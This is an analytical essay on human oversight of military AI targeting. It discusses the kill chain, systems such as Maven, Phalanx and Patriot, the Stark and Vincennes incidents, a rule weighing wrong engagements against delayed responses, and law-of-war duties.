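# Human oversight of military AI: when a person must approve the use of force, and what that costs in reaction time

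## What human oversight of military AI means

Human oversight of military AI means that people approve, watch or stop what software does when armed forces use it to find and attack targets. It applies to software that proposes targets and leaves the attack to people, and to weapons that choose targets and fire on their own.

Software that proposes targets is already in daily use. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, an American command-and-control program whose main technology contractor is reportedly Palantir. All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and it helped American forces strike thousands of targets in the early days of the war with Iran. After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to the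 Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank cited by Al-Monitor (2026). We can only guess how much Maven contributed to that pace, because neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on its performance. NATO's own version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026).

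Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range, went into service in 1980 and can search for a threat, evaluate it and shoot without an order for each shot. Navies therefore had to decide when a machine may fire without approval, decades before the machine learning in today's systems existed.

### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out six steps for attacking a target that was not in that day's plan: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the kill chain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the wording to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff.

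Suppose a lorry that may carry a missile launcher drives out of a barn. Finding it means noticing it in a stream of images. Computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures, can mark the lorry so that an analyst looks at that image instead of thousands of others. Fixing the lorry means establishing what and where it is well enough to attack, and software can combine reports from several sensors into one identification and one position. Officers also estimate how long the lorry will stay exposed. The decision window is the time between identifying a possible target and the last moment at which a response still works, and every later step uses some of it.

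Tracking keeps sensors on the lorry as it moves. A drone can do this with image recognition, but if it loses the lorry, its operators may have to fix the lorry's position again.

Most of the human judgement falls in the step the Air Force calls "target". Officers choose a weapon, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and obtain approval to attack. This can be the longest step. Software can pair a target with an available weapon and pass the request for approval upwards. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses the Maven system for much of this work. Maven combines sensor data, helps soldiers identify and choose targets, carries the request for approval through the chain of command, and stores the damage reports afterwards.

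In the engage step, someone confirms that the lorry is hostile and orders a crew to fire. In an autonomous weapon, software makes that last identification and fires. The attack ends with an assessment, in which sensors gather evidence of what the strike did. Image recognition can help by comparing pictures from before and after. One use of force against one target, such as this shot, is called an engagement.

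When the U.S. Air Force knows about a target in advance, it normally plans 72 to 96 hours ahead, so a few minutes for a person to review and approve the strike hardly matter. When a target is fleeting, officers may have only minutes to complete every step, so they try to carry out the steps at the same time.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system, such as Maven, is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared the two for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. They found that autonomous weapons are used only when a mission is under way, while decision-support systems are used throughout the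 process, from drawing up target lists to judging results. Decision-support software can therefore shape a decision to attack long before the attack begins.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also do harm in different ways. Suppose image-recognition software mistakes a school bus for the lorry with the launcher. In an autonomous weapon, that error can lead directly to a strike. In a decision-support system, it puts a wrong entry on a screen, and people die only if somebody acts on it. The person in between is a real protection if he or she can notice the error and does. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can turn that person into a passive approver. They add that the line between the two kinds of system can blur, depending on how armed forces use them. If an officer accepts every proposal within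 seconds, a decision-support system works much like an autonomous weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for the human's role comes from control engineering. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) found it in a 1965 NASA report that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Military writers now use three terms.

- In the loop: a person must approve each engagement before it happens. The 18th Airborne Corps uses Maven in this way, because the chain of command has to approve a strike.
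- On the loop: the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx works like this when its crew sets it to automatic.
- Out of the loop: the system engages and no person can step in during the engagement. A landmine is the plainest case. It needs no AI, yet some experts count it as an autonomous weapon, as Blanchard and Bruun note.

A commander who receives recommendations from an AI is in the loop under these definitions, but Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, thinks this ensures less oversight than it seems to. He expects the greatest advantage to come from recommendations that surprise experienced officers, as one move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo surprised professional players in 2016. A commander who cannot see why a plan should work must choose between following the AI's recommendation and trusting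 her own judgement. She has the authority to decide but may be unable to judge the plan on its merits.

The terms are also ambiguous because they don't specify which decisions the loop includes. An essay in Providence (2024) illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot picks out an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set area, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates its own course to hit it. A human is in the loop if it includes the pilot's decision to fire, but not if it covers only the last part of the flight.

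The AMRAAM pilot approves both the target and the missile's release. In other arrangements, the person approves less. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside fighters, and Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2022 that the pilot would in effect be "calling plays", as a coach does in American football. DiNapoli asks whether that puts the pilot in the loop, and whether the answer changes if the uncrewed aircraft leaves its task to deal with a sudden threat. In such a case, the pilot has approved a mission but may not know what the aircraft will fire at or when.

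Even when a person approves each shot, the approval can involve little judgment. The US Army's C-RAM gun system detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator presses a button to certify the target, and a former operator described the time available as close to the limit of human reaction. Some critics say that such an operator is really out of the loop. DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should stop using these terms altogether, since a person counts as "in the loop" whether or not they are paying attention. He is right that the label is no standard for policy, but it still works as shorthand if the speaker specifies whether the person approves the target, the weapon's release, or only the mission.

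### Levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. In between, the computer may offer options, recommend one, carry it out if the person approves, or give the person a limited time to veto it before acting. Approval corresponds to a human in the loop and a veto to a human on the loop. The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, perhaps because of distraction or too many alarms, the weapon fires under a veto rule but not under an approval rule.

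A single number for a whole system still hides differences between its functions. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Three of the systems above get quite different ratings this way.

| Function | Maven Smart System | AMRAAM after release | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
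| Gathering information | Software collects data from many sensors | The missile uses its own radar | The gun uses its own radar |
| Analysing it | Software marks possible targets and analysts review them | Software picks up the aircraft | Software evaluates the threat |
| Deciding | People choose the target and approve the strike | The pilot has already chosen the target | Software selects the target, and the crew can stop it |
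| Acting | Crews fire | Software steers the missile | The gun fires by itself |

The level of oversight can also differ by function. An army might let software sort images with little supervision and still require an officer to approve every strike. But the functions depend on one another. An officer who sees only the targets the software has marked can reject a wrong one but cannot notice a launcher the software missed.

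### Why armed forces want fewer people involved

Commanders most often cite speed as the reason to give machines more of the work. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the command that defends North American airspace, told a Senate committee that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. In the testimony, which DiNapoli quotes, he said people would keep the decisions that call for moral judgement and machines would make the rest at "the speed of relevance". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran campaign, was more cautious in March 2026. In a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reproduces, he said people would always make the final decision to shoot, while AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds.

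A defender cannot control how long an incoming missile leaves for a decision. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* describes missile defences that respond by themselves within set limits, and notes that many simultaneous inputs would overwhelm an operator. An attacker has more choice about the pace, except against fleeting targets, and wants speed as an advantage over the enemy. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that a force able to shrink the kill chain from hours to seconds makes its adversary obsolete, according to Al-Monitor. That advantage is a reason to speed up the search and the paperwork, but it is a weaker reason to remove the person who approves the strike than the need to stop a missile seconds away.

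Vulnerable radio links are another reason to build drones that can attack without human approval. A person who approves a distant drone's attack needs to receive its pictures and send back an answer, and an enemy who jams or cuts the link stops both. The designer can program the drone to turn back, wait, or carry on alone when this happens. Only a drone that carries on alone can complete the attack, and it must be able to select and engage a target without approval. Having a human on the loop, who can veto an attack but need not approve it, does not solve the problem, because the veto travels over the same link.

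Armed forces are also short of people. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US history. The Corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. However, the Corps developed and tested the system in exercises with practice targets, so the comparison is between an exercise and a war. Army leaders hope to have firing units choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. As an illustration, if 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Such a plan would work only if the review time, which is the time a person needs to check one proposed engagement, is no more than 72 seconds.

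Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) predicted in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that each system that worked well would add to these pressures, pushing people first into supervision and then into the role of a "killswitch operator", unless a treaty prevented it. American statements since then have moved partly in that direction. DiNapoli cites a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who said in 2021 that his forces had no authority to take the human out of the loop, and the department's head of AI, who by 2024 doubted that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also sees a trend towards looser constraints on where, and against what, armed forces use autonomous weapons. Admiral Cooper's assurance suggests the opposite, at least for strikes that people plan.

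### How approval can prevent harm and cause it

Requiring a person to authorise force does little if that person lacks the time or information to disagree with the machine. Public argument still tends to treat the person as the safeguard. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let its language models be used for fully autonomous weapons, which sharpened a dispute with the US Department of Defense. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, objects that such a restriction seems to make the mere presence of an authorising human the central protection.

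Even when human approval works as intended, the delay can be dangerous. When an unidentified aircraft flies towards a warship and does not answer the radio, the officer on watch must decide, without knowing what it is, whether to hold fire for another half minute to check. If it is an airliner, waiting prevents a wrong engagement, an attack on a person or object that should not have been attacked. If it is an attacker, waiting may lead to a missed threat, a real threat that gets through because the response was late or withheld.

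The U.S. Air Force asks commanders who speed up an attack to weigh the risk of friendly fire, civilian harm and breaches of the law of war against the risk of striking too late and exposing their own forces to harm. Requiring approval for every action means more missed threats, while never requiring it means more wrong engagements. The oversight threshold lies between these extremes and sets the conditions of stakes, time and reliability under which an action needs a person's approval. An attack planned over three days can meet a strict threshold with almost no added delay, but a ship with seconds to stop a missile may be unable to meet it.

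## Weighing a wrong attack against a late response

An armed force can estimate in advance how long a person will have to approve an engagement. Planners divide the distance at which sensors first see a threat by the threat's speed to get the time to impact. They then subtract the time needed to detect and classify the object and the time the response takes to work, such as an interceptor missile's flight time. The remainder is the decision window. The table gives three illustrative cases and assumes that classification and response take 10 seconds each.

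| Threat | Speed | Distance when first seen | Time to impact | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missile | 300 m/s | 24 km | 80 s | 60 s |
| Faster missile | 1,000 m/s | 24 km | 24 s | 4 s |
| Small drone | 50 m/s | 3 km | 60 s | 40 s |

The drone flies at a twentieth of the faster missile's speed, but it leaves only 40 seconds because the sensors don't detect it until it is 3 km away. Detecting it at 6 km would add a minute, which may be an easier way to keep a person in the loop than training people to decide faster. A strike that officers plan over three or four days leaves plenty of time for review under any of these assumptions.

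The time to decide can run out well before impact. A warship's crew facing an aircraft, for example, will want to shoot before the aircraft is close enough to launch a missile at them.

Investigators have timed a few real decisions. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided, and General George Crist, who led US Central Command, estimated that the captain actually had less than a minute to decide. In 2003 the crew of a Patriot, an American ground-based air-defence system, had about one minute to decide whether to engage what turned out to be a British Tornado jet,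 according to an inquiry summary published by the UK government.

Both crews shot down the wrong aircraft. We know these timings only because the decisions went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often people decide correctly in a minute. Still, a decision that takes that long would barely be in time for the slower missile in the table and too late for the other two threats.

In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), Christi Montgomery, a US Navy commander, argues that American rules requiring human judgement over the use of force rest on outdated assumptions about how much time there is. Her main example is Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, which can detect a threat, select a weapon and fire without human help. The Navy deliberately keeps a person in that sequence, partly through a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. Montgomery imagines an attack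 on such a ship in which the crew gets less than five seconds' warning of missiles flying at three times the speed of sound, which is too little time for anyone to check a target.

### Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop

Much of the military argument about speed goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist. He described fighting as a repeated cycle in which a person observes the situation, orients (works out what it means), decides and acts. Each action changes the situation. In the popular version, the side that completes the cycle faster wins because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

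An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, applies this to AI. The author argues that software can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An opponent who also leaves the decision to a machine would be faster by orders of magnitude, so human review would be a handicap as well as a safeguard.

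Boyd cared about more than speed. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, points out that Boyd put orientation at the centre of the loop. People's experience, culture and expectations shape what they notice, and therefore what they decide and do. A crew with the wrong orientation will reach the wrong decision sooner if it hurries. Johnson also argues that machines cannot orient for commanders, but he bases that claim on theories of war and complex systems rather than on tests of AI.

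Johnson also reports the criticism that the loop is too abstract and has little use outside air combat, and he defends it as an analogy rather than a tested theory. An analogy can't establish how many seconds a commander should spend on a check, but it does help explain the choice a commander has when software saves time on observing. The commander can use the saved seconds to shoot earlier or to give a person longer to work out what the object is.

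### A rule for error and delay

Suppose that software proposes an engagement and a commander has to choose between letting it fire and having a person check first. If the machine acts alone, the expected harm from error is the chance of a wrong engagement multiplied by the harm one would do. A check reduces that chance, if it works. But it also makes it more likely that a real threat gets through, because the reviewer may answer too late or refuse by mistake. Review is worth its delay when

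(eM − eH) × CW > q × CL

- eM is the chance of a wrong engagement without review, and eH is the chance with review.
- CW is the cost of a wrong engagement.
- q is the added chance that delay or a mistaken refusal lets a threat through.
- CL is the cost of a threat that gets through.

For example, if a machine is wrong in 2% of its engagements and a reviewer brings this down to 0.5%, the reviewer prevents 15 wrong engagements in every 1,000. If reviewing a planned strike lets a threat through in one case in 1,000 (q = 0.1%), review is worthwhile unless a missed threat is more than 15 times as harmful as a wrong engagement. If waiting for approval on a ship under attack lets a threat through in 400 cases in 1,000 (q = 40%), review is worthwhile only if a wrong engagement is more than about 27 times as harmful as a missed threat.

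The two examples differ only in time pressure, not in how good the machine or the reviewer is. A commander who thought a wrong attack and a late response equally bad would require approval for the planned strike and let the ship's defences fire without it.

The value of q depends on how the review time compares with the decision window. While the review fits inside the window, the only harm is the occasional mistaken refusal. Once it runs over, q rises steeply. Waiting inside the window can therefore do very little harm, and it may give time to identify the object. The British inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

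By the same rule, review is useless if the reviewer approves everything. In that case eH equals eM and the left side of the inequality is zero, so any delay means review does more harm than good. The Cipher Brief's essay describes this as the worst of both options, since the force decides more slowly with no added safety. The 0.5% above is only an assumption, and experiments would have to measure how often real reviewers reduce error.

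### Letting the machine pass on doubtful cases

So far the rule treats all of a machine's proposals alike, although the machine's confidence will vary from one to the next. A military force could let the machine act on the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. This is one form of abstention, in which a system doesn't act on a case when its confidence is low, but passes the case to a person or leaves it alone.

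In 1970, in work on pattern recognition, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed the best way for a machine to decide when to act and when to pass a case on. His rule applies to a machine that can estimate how likely its best answer is to be right. The machine should divide the harm from passing the case on by the harm from an error, and act unless its chance of being wrong is greater than that ratio. Chow called passing a case on the "reject option". For example, if handing a case to a person does a twentieth as much harm as a wrong answer, the machine should act only when it is at least 95% sure.

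Delay makes handing a decision to a person more harmful, so the certainty that Chow's rule requires of the machine falls as time runs out. With only two possible answers, such as hostile or harmless, the machine should never hand over once doing so is more than half as harmful as an error, because its more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. This simple form of the rule treats all errors as equally harmful, which they aren't when one destroys an airliner and the other a ship, but engineers can give each error its own weight.

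Under Chow's rule, the decision to hand over a case depends only on the machine's uncertainty and a fixed penalty for handing over. But a person may be no better at the cases where the machine is uncertain. Fog that hides a vehicle from the camera also hides it from an analyst looking at the same picture. In learning to defer, engineers train the system on records of its own decisions and people's, so that it hands over only the cases a person is likely to handle better. If the machine is 80% likely to be right about the vehicle in the fog and an analyst 75%, handing over loses both time and accuracy. Handing over is worthwhile, if there is time, when the object is a decoy that the machine identifies correctly 90% of the time and an analyst 99%.

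This amounts to applying the error-against-delay rule case by case, with separate values of eM and eH for each. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues take a similar view in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024), a paper for the US Army Research Laboratory. They cite a framework in which the best division of work between people and AI depends on how complex the task is, how much time is available and how certain the information is.

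Both methods rely on the machine's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. In combat, when the machine is wrong but that estimate is low, it will not pass the case to a person. Learning to defer also needs many examples of human decisions with known outcomes, and armed forces have few of those from real attacks.

### When most alarms are false

An accurate detector can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a ship's radar follows 10,000 objects over some period, and 10 of them are hostile. The software detects 99% of the hostile objects and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

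The reason is the base rate, the share of tracks that are hostile. If half of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, 99% of the same software's alarms would be correct. A supplier who advertises "99% detection and 1% false alarms" therefore hasn't told the buyer how often the weapon would fire at the wrong thing.

The base rate can reverse the rule's answer. If the weapon fired at every alarm in the first example, eM would be about 91%. Suppose a reviewer could reduce this to 10%, but waiting for the reviewer would let 40% of the real attackers through. Only 9% of the alarms are real attackers, so q is 40% of 9%, or 3.6%. Review would then be worthwhile unless a missed threat did more than about 22 times as much harm as a wrong engagement. The delay harms each genuine defence as much as it did on the ship under attack, but the reviewer now has far more mistakes to catch.

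During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. According to Fox News, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed these incidents in general to the difficulty of tracking one missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft. SpaceNews reported that the task force also thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

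Two of the 11 objects that Patriot shot down, almost one in five, were therefore friendly. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but this share is much higher than the 2% in the earlier example.

### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

Two American warships made opposite errors in the Persian Gulf, fourteen months apart. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling there while Iraq and Iran were attacking each other's shipping. An Iraqi fighter was flying south over the water. According to the 1987 investigation released by the US Navy (2018), a briefer on the rules of engagement had said, before Stark joined the American naval force in the region, that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The tactical action officer, who was running the ship's combat centre, assumed that the fighter would pass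 harmlessly.

At about 9.03 pm, when the fighter was 43 nautical miles (80 km) away, a petty officer asked for permission to send it a standard radio warning. The officer replied, "No, wait." The fighter carried Exocet missiles with a nominal range of 38 nautical miles. About two minutes later it turned towards the ship, and at first nobody in the combat centre noticed. It fired its first missile at about 9.07, around the time the officer saw the turn. The officer had a colleague call the captain, who was not in his cabin or on the bridge, and ordered a warning. The fighter fired a second missile at about 9.08, and both hit the ship at about 9.09, killing 37 sailors.

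Stark's crew never fired a weapon or launched a decoy. The ship's Phalanx gun, which could have engaged the missiles by itself, stayed in stand-by throughout. The captain gave a slightly different account soon after the attack, saying he had kept the gun in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. In either stand-by or manual mode, someone on board had to act before the gun would fire.

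Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. About four minutes passed between the fighter's turn and the first hit, longer than many decision windows. The crew lost that time because they did not recognise the threat, so a quicker approval procedure would not have saved the ship. A Phalanx gun already in automatic mode might have, although Stark's had intermittently failed one of its tests.

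After the attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which emphasised that they did not have to be shot at before responding. On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled service to Dubai with about 290 people on board.

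The crew of Vincennes briefly picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft, and an operator reported the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. A sailor checked the flight schedule and found no airliner due at that time. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

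The captain planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited almost two minutes longer because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. In the last half-minute before his decision, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking his display, which would have shown the correct altitude. The captain gave the order to fire when the aircraft was about nine miles away, and everyone on board the aircraft died.

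American commanders disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one piece of information settled the decision. Even without the F-14 report, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was defending the captain, but his argument is worrying for human oversight. If an unidentified aircraft counts as hostile until someone proves otherwise, a reviewer can prevent a wrong attack only by finding that proof in time.

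The crew took the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings as a sign of hostile intent, but an airline pilot who has just taken off is normally listening to air traffic control. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, only one of the warnings, sent 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough. An airliner and an attacker would both probably have stayed silent, so the silence was little help in telling them apart.

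Going by the base rate, the aircraft was more likely to be an airliner. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic centre in the week ending 13 July 1988, while the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on a ship had been in February. But the crew had reasons to think this day was different. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and the ship was already in a gun battle. Nobody could have known exactly how many aircraft flying into such a battle would be hostile.

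Crist's review cites a medical explanation for the altitude error, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit. The ship's sensors had collected accurate data, so in Boyd's terms the crew went wrong when orienting rather than when observing. Software reading the altitude directly would not have made that mistake, but it would still have had to tell an airliner from a fighter. Aegis could not do that, and Crowe noted that the Navy had left the identification to human judgement.

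The 37 deaths on the Stark may also have made commanders in the Gulf more willing to fire. Two incidents can't prove this, but under the revised rules commanders did have to worry more about missing a threat, which would make a wrong attack more likely.

### Lives, property and actions that can be undone

The rule requires CW and CL to be measured on the same scale, but one may be a number of deaths and the other a sum of money. Safety engineers sort both kinds of loss into severity categories, but a commander still has to decide how much property is worth a risk to life.

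Sometimes the answer is easy. If an unidentified aircraft approaches an unattended fuel depot, a missed threat would destroy some fuel, while a wrong engagement might kill everyone on an airliner. Even if q is 40%, most people would think those deaths more than 27 times as bad as the loss of the fuel, so a person should have to approve the shot. If a small drone approaches a crowded barracks, the machine should fire without waiting, because a missed threat could kill dozens of soldiers and a wrong engagement might destroy a friendly drone. Planners must also consider what depends on the property, since the loss of a hospital's generator can kill patients.

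When lives are at risk on both sides, the result depends heavily on the error rates. About 290 people died on Flight 655 and 37 on Stark, so a crude comparison of deaths alone gives a ratio of roughly eight to one. That is well below the 27 to one in the example of the ship under attack, so the rule would favour firing without review even though the aircraft might be a full airliner. With the low base rate in the alarm example, the rule would strongly favour review. A commander who uses the wrong example could therefore follow the rule correctly and still cause a disaster.

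Some actions need no such calculation because they do little harm if they are mistaken. A radio warning to a harmless aircraft does almost none, so a petty officer or a machine can send one without asking. Stark's rules of engagement called for graduated action of this kind, but the tactical action officer held back the warning, the least harmful step available. He could also have had the Phalanx made ready and called the captain earlier.

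The Cipher Brief's essay draws the same distinction in cyber defence. Letting software patch a flaw in an isolated computer system is very different from letting it choose people to kill, but a blanket requirement for a human in the loop treats the two alike. The essay suggests classifying actions by whether they can be reversed, how far their effects can spread and how serious the consequences would be.

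A reversible action can provoke an irreversible response. A ship's crew can switch off the radar that guides its missiles, but a pilot targeted by that radar may already have mistaken it for the start of an attack and fired. Commanders should therefore count likely reactions among the risks before they let a machine take such actions without human approval.

### Unknown probabilities and shared errors

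Commanders rarely know the probabilities in the rule. Tests can estimate eM, but only for conditions like those of the test, and q depends partly on what the enemy does. The rule can therefore give a result that looks exact but is based on guesses.

Even so, a rough estimate is sometimes enough. Suppose a commander regards the two kinds of harm as equally bad. On the ship where q is 40%, review is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than 40 percentage points. She doesn't need to know whether the machine is wrong 2% or 10% of the time, because review isn't worthwhile in either case. For the planned strike, review is worthwhile if it prevents more than one wrong engagement in 1,000, which should be easy for a careful reviewer.

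Between these extremes, the answer can depend on an estimate that nobody can check. If the ship's defences were wrong in 2% of engagements, a wrong engagement would have to be 27 times as bad as a missed threat to justify review. If they were wrong in 20%, close to Patriot's record in 2003, it would have to be only about twice as bad. When plausible estimates give both answers, the calculation does not settle the matter, and the commander has to decide which error she is more willing to risk.

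A second difficulty is that many weapons can make the same mistake at once. If 100 weapons each have a 2% chance of making a wrong attack and their errors are independent, about two will go wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in 10,000. If they all run the same software and fail under the same conditions, there may instead be a 2% chance that all 100 go wrong together. The average is two in both cases, so comparing averages doesn't distinguish them. But 100 wrong attacks in an hour could destroy a friendly unit or start a war, and the harm may be much more than 50 times that of two.

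The system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were a possible source of such shared errors. The British inquiry found that the criteria programmed into Patriot's computer were generic and should have been much tighter for the known threat from Iraq. Every battery that used them would have had the same weakness. Besides the two aircraft it shot down, Patriot mistakenly tracked a third, an American fighter, which responded by bombing the battery's radar.

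People share errors too. On the Vincennes, three other members of the watch supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that the three had reached it independently. A second reviewer reduces the error rate much less if both reviewers rely on the same excited report. To get the full benefit, the second person must look at the original data, which takes longer and so increases q.

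### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Some opponents of autonomous weapons reject this kind of calculation altogether because they believe a machine must not decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. One argument is that it violates human dignity to die by the decision of something that cannot understand what a death is or choose to show mercy. Another is that someone must be able to answer for a killing, and a machine can't. On this view, the need for a human decision limits what commanders may do, much like the ban on killing prisoners, and saving time cannot justify ignoring it.

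Montgomery interviewed US Navy operators of Aegis combat systems and found a similar shared conviction that the decision to use lethal force belongs to a human, the commanding officer. The operators also did not trust Aegis to perform well enough by itself. Better engineering might reduce that distrust, but it would not change their view that the decision belongs to a person.

The main reply is that requiring a person's approval can also cause avoidable deaths. If a machine would make fewer wrong attacks than a person, leaving the decision to the person means that more civilians and friendly troops die. Sailors can also die when their ship is hit while someone is still checking. Montgomery argues that trustworthy AI could improve both self-defence and compliance with the law of war, especially when there is little time and human judgement is most likely to fail. Patriot's record in 2003 is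 a reason not to assume that such systems already exist.

Even if the machine were more accurate, the reply would not refute the argument from dignity, which does not depend on the machine being less accurate. But the reply does show that following the argument would do some harm, possibly to people who had no say in the matter.

The argument from responsibility is weaker when the person approving an attack could not really have checked the target. According to The Cipher Brief's essay, it makes no sense to hold an operator solely responsible if he approves targets faster and in greater numbers than he can assess. More of the responsibility then falls on the developers, the testers and the commanders who decided what the system could do. They can be held responsible for a killing even if nobody approved the specific shot, though none of them judged the person who died.

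The objection and the reply conflict less often in practice than the argument suggests. A gun that shoots down a missile isn't aimed at a person, so the objection hardly applies to many of the defences that have the least time. In a planned attack on people, requiring a human decision adds little delay, so few lives are lost by it. The conflict is sharpest when a crewed aircraft flies towards a ship and the ship's crew has less than a minute to respond. Anyone who insists on a human decision in that case has to accept that some attackers will get through while an officer is still trying to identify them.

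## What laws and military rules require

A rule may require a commander to wait for a person's check even if the commander thinks it is not worth the delay. The law of armed conflict, national policies and engineering standards affect how much of an attack a machine may carry out. Very few require a person to approve each engagement, and they usually call for human judgement earlier, when officers plan an attack or when officials decide whether to develop a weapon.

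### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, applies to all weapons, whether or not they use AI. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.
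- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

These duties fall on people, but the protocol does not require a person to approve each engagement. One attack can include many engagements, and a commander can judge them together if she knows enough about what the weapon will meet. For example, she can check the target and consider the risk to civilians before she activates a weapon that attacks only one class of warship, for two hours, in open sea with no other ships. If she sends the same weapon into a busy strait for a week, she can do neither properly. Anews' *Why is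 the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes this problem, in which the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The less a commander can predict, the stronger the legal case for requiring a person's approval during the attack.

Proportionality is probably the hardest of the three duties to automate. Suppose the missile launcher from the earlier example is parked beside a clinic. Software may be able to estimate how many patients a strike would kill, but the military advantage depends on the commander's plans. Destroying the launcher could be very valuable on the morning of an offensive and worth almost nothing after a ceasefire. An officer can decide in advance how much civilian harm a type of target would justify, but somebody has to revise that decision when the situation changes.

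The duty to take feasible precautions depends on the time available, because states commonly read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances. Officers who plan a strike over three days can compare several sources, so their duty includes doing so, while a ship's crew with four seconds can check almost nothing. However, commanders often control how much time there is. A headquarters that decides to approve 1,000 targets an hour with 20 people has created the shortage of time itself, so it has a much weaker excuse for skipping checks than a crew facing an incoming missile.

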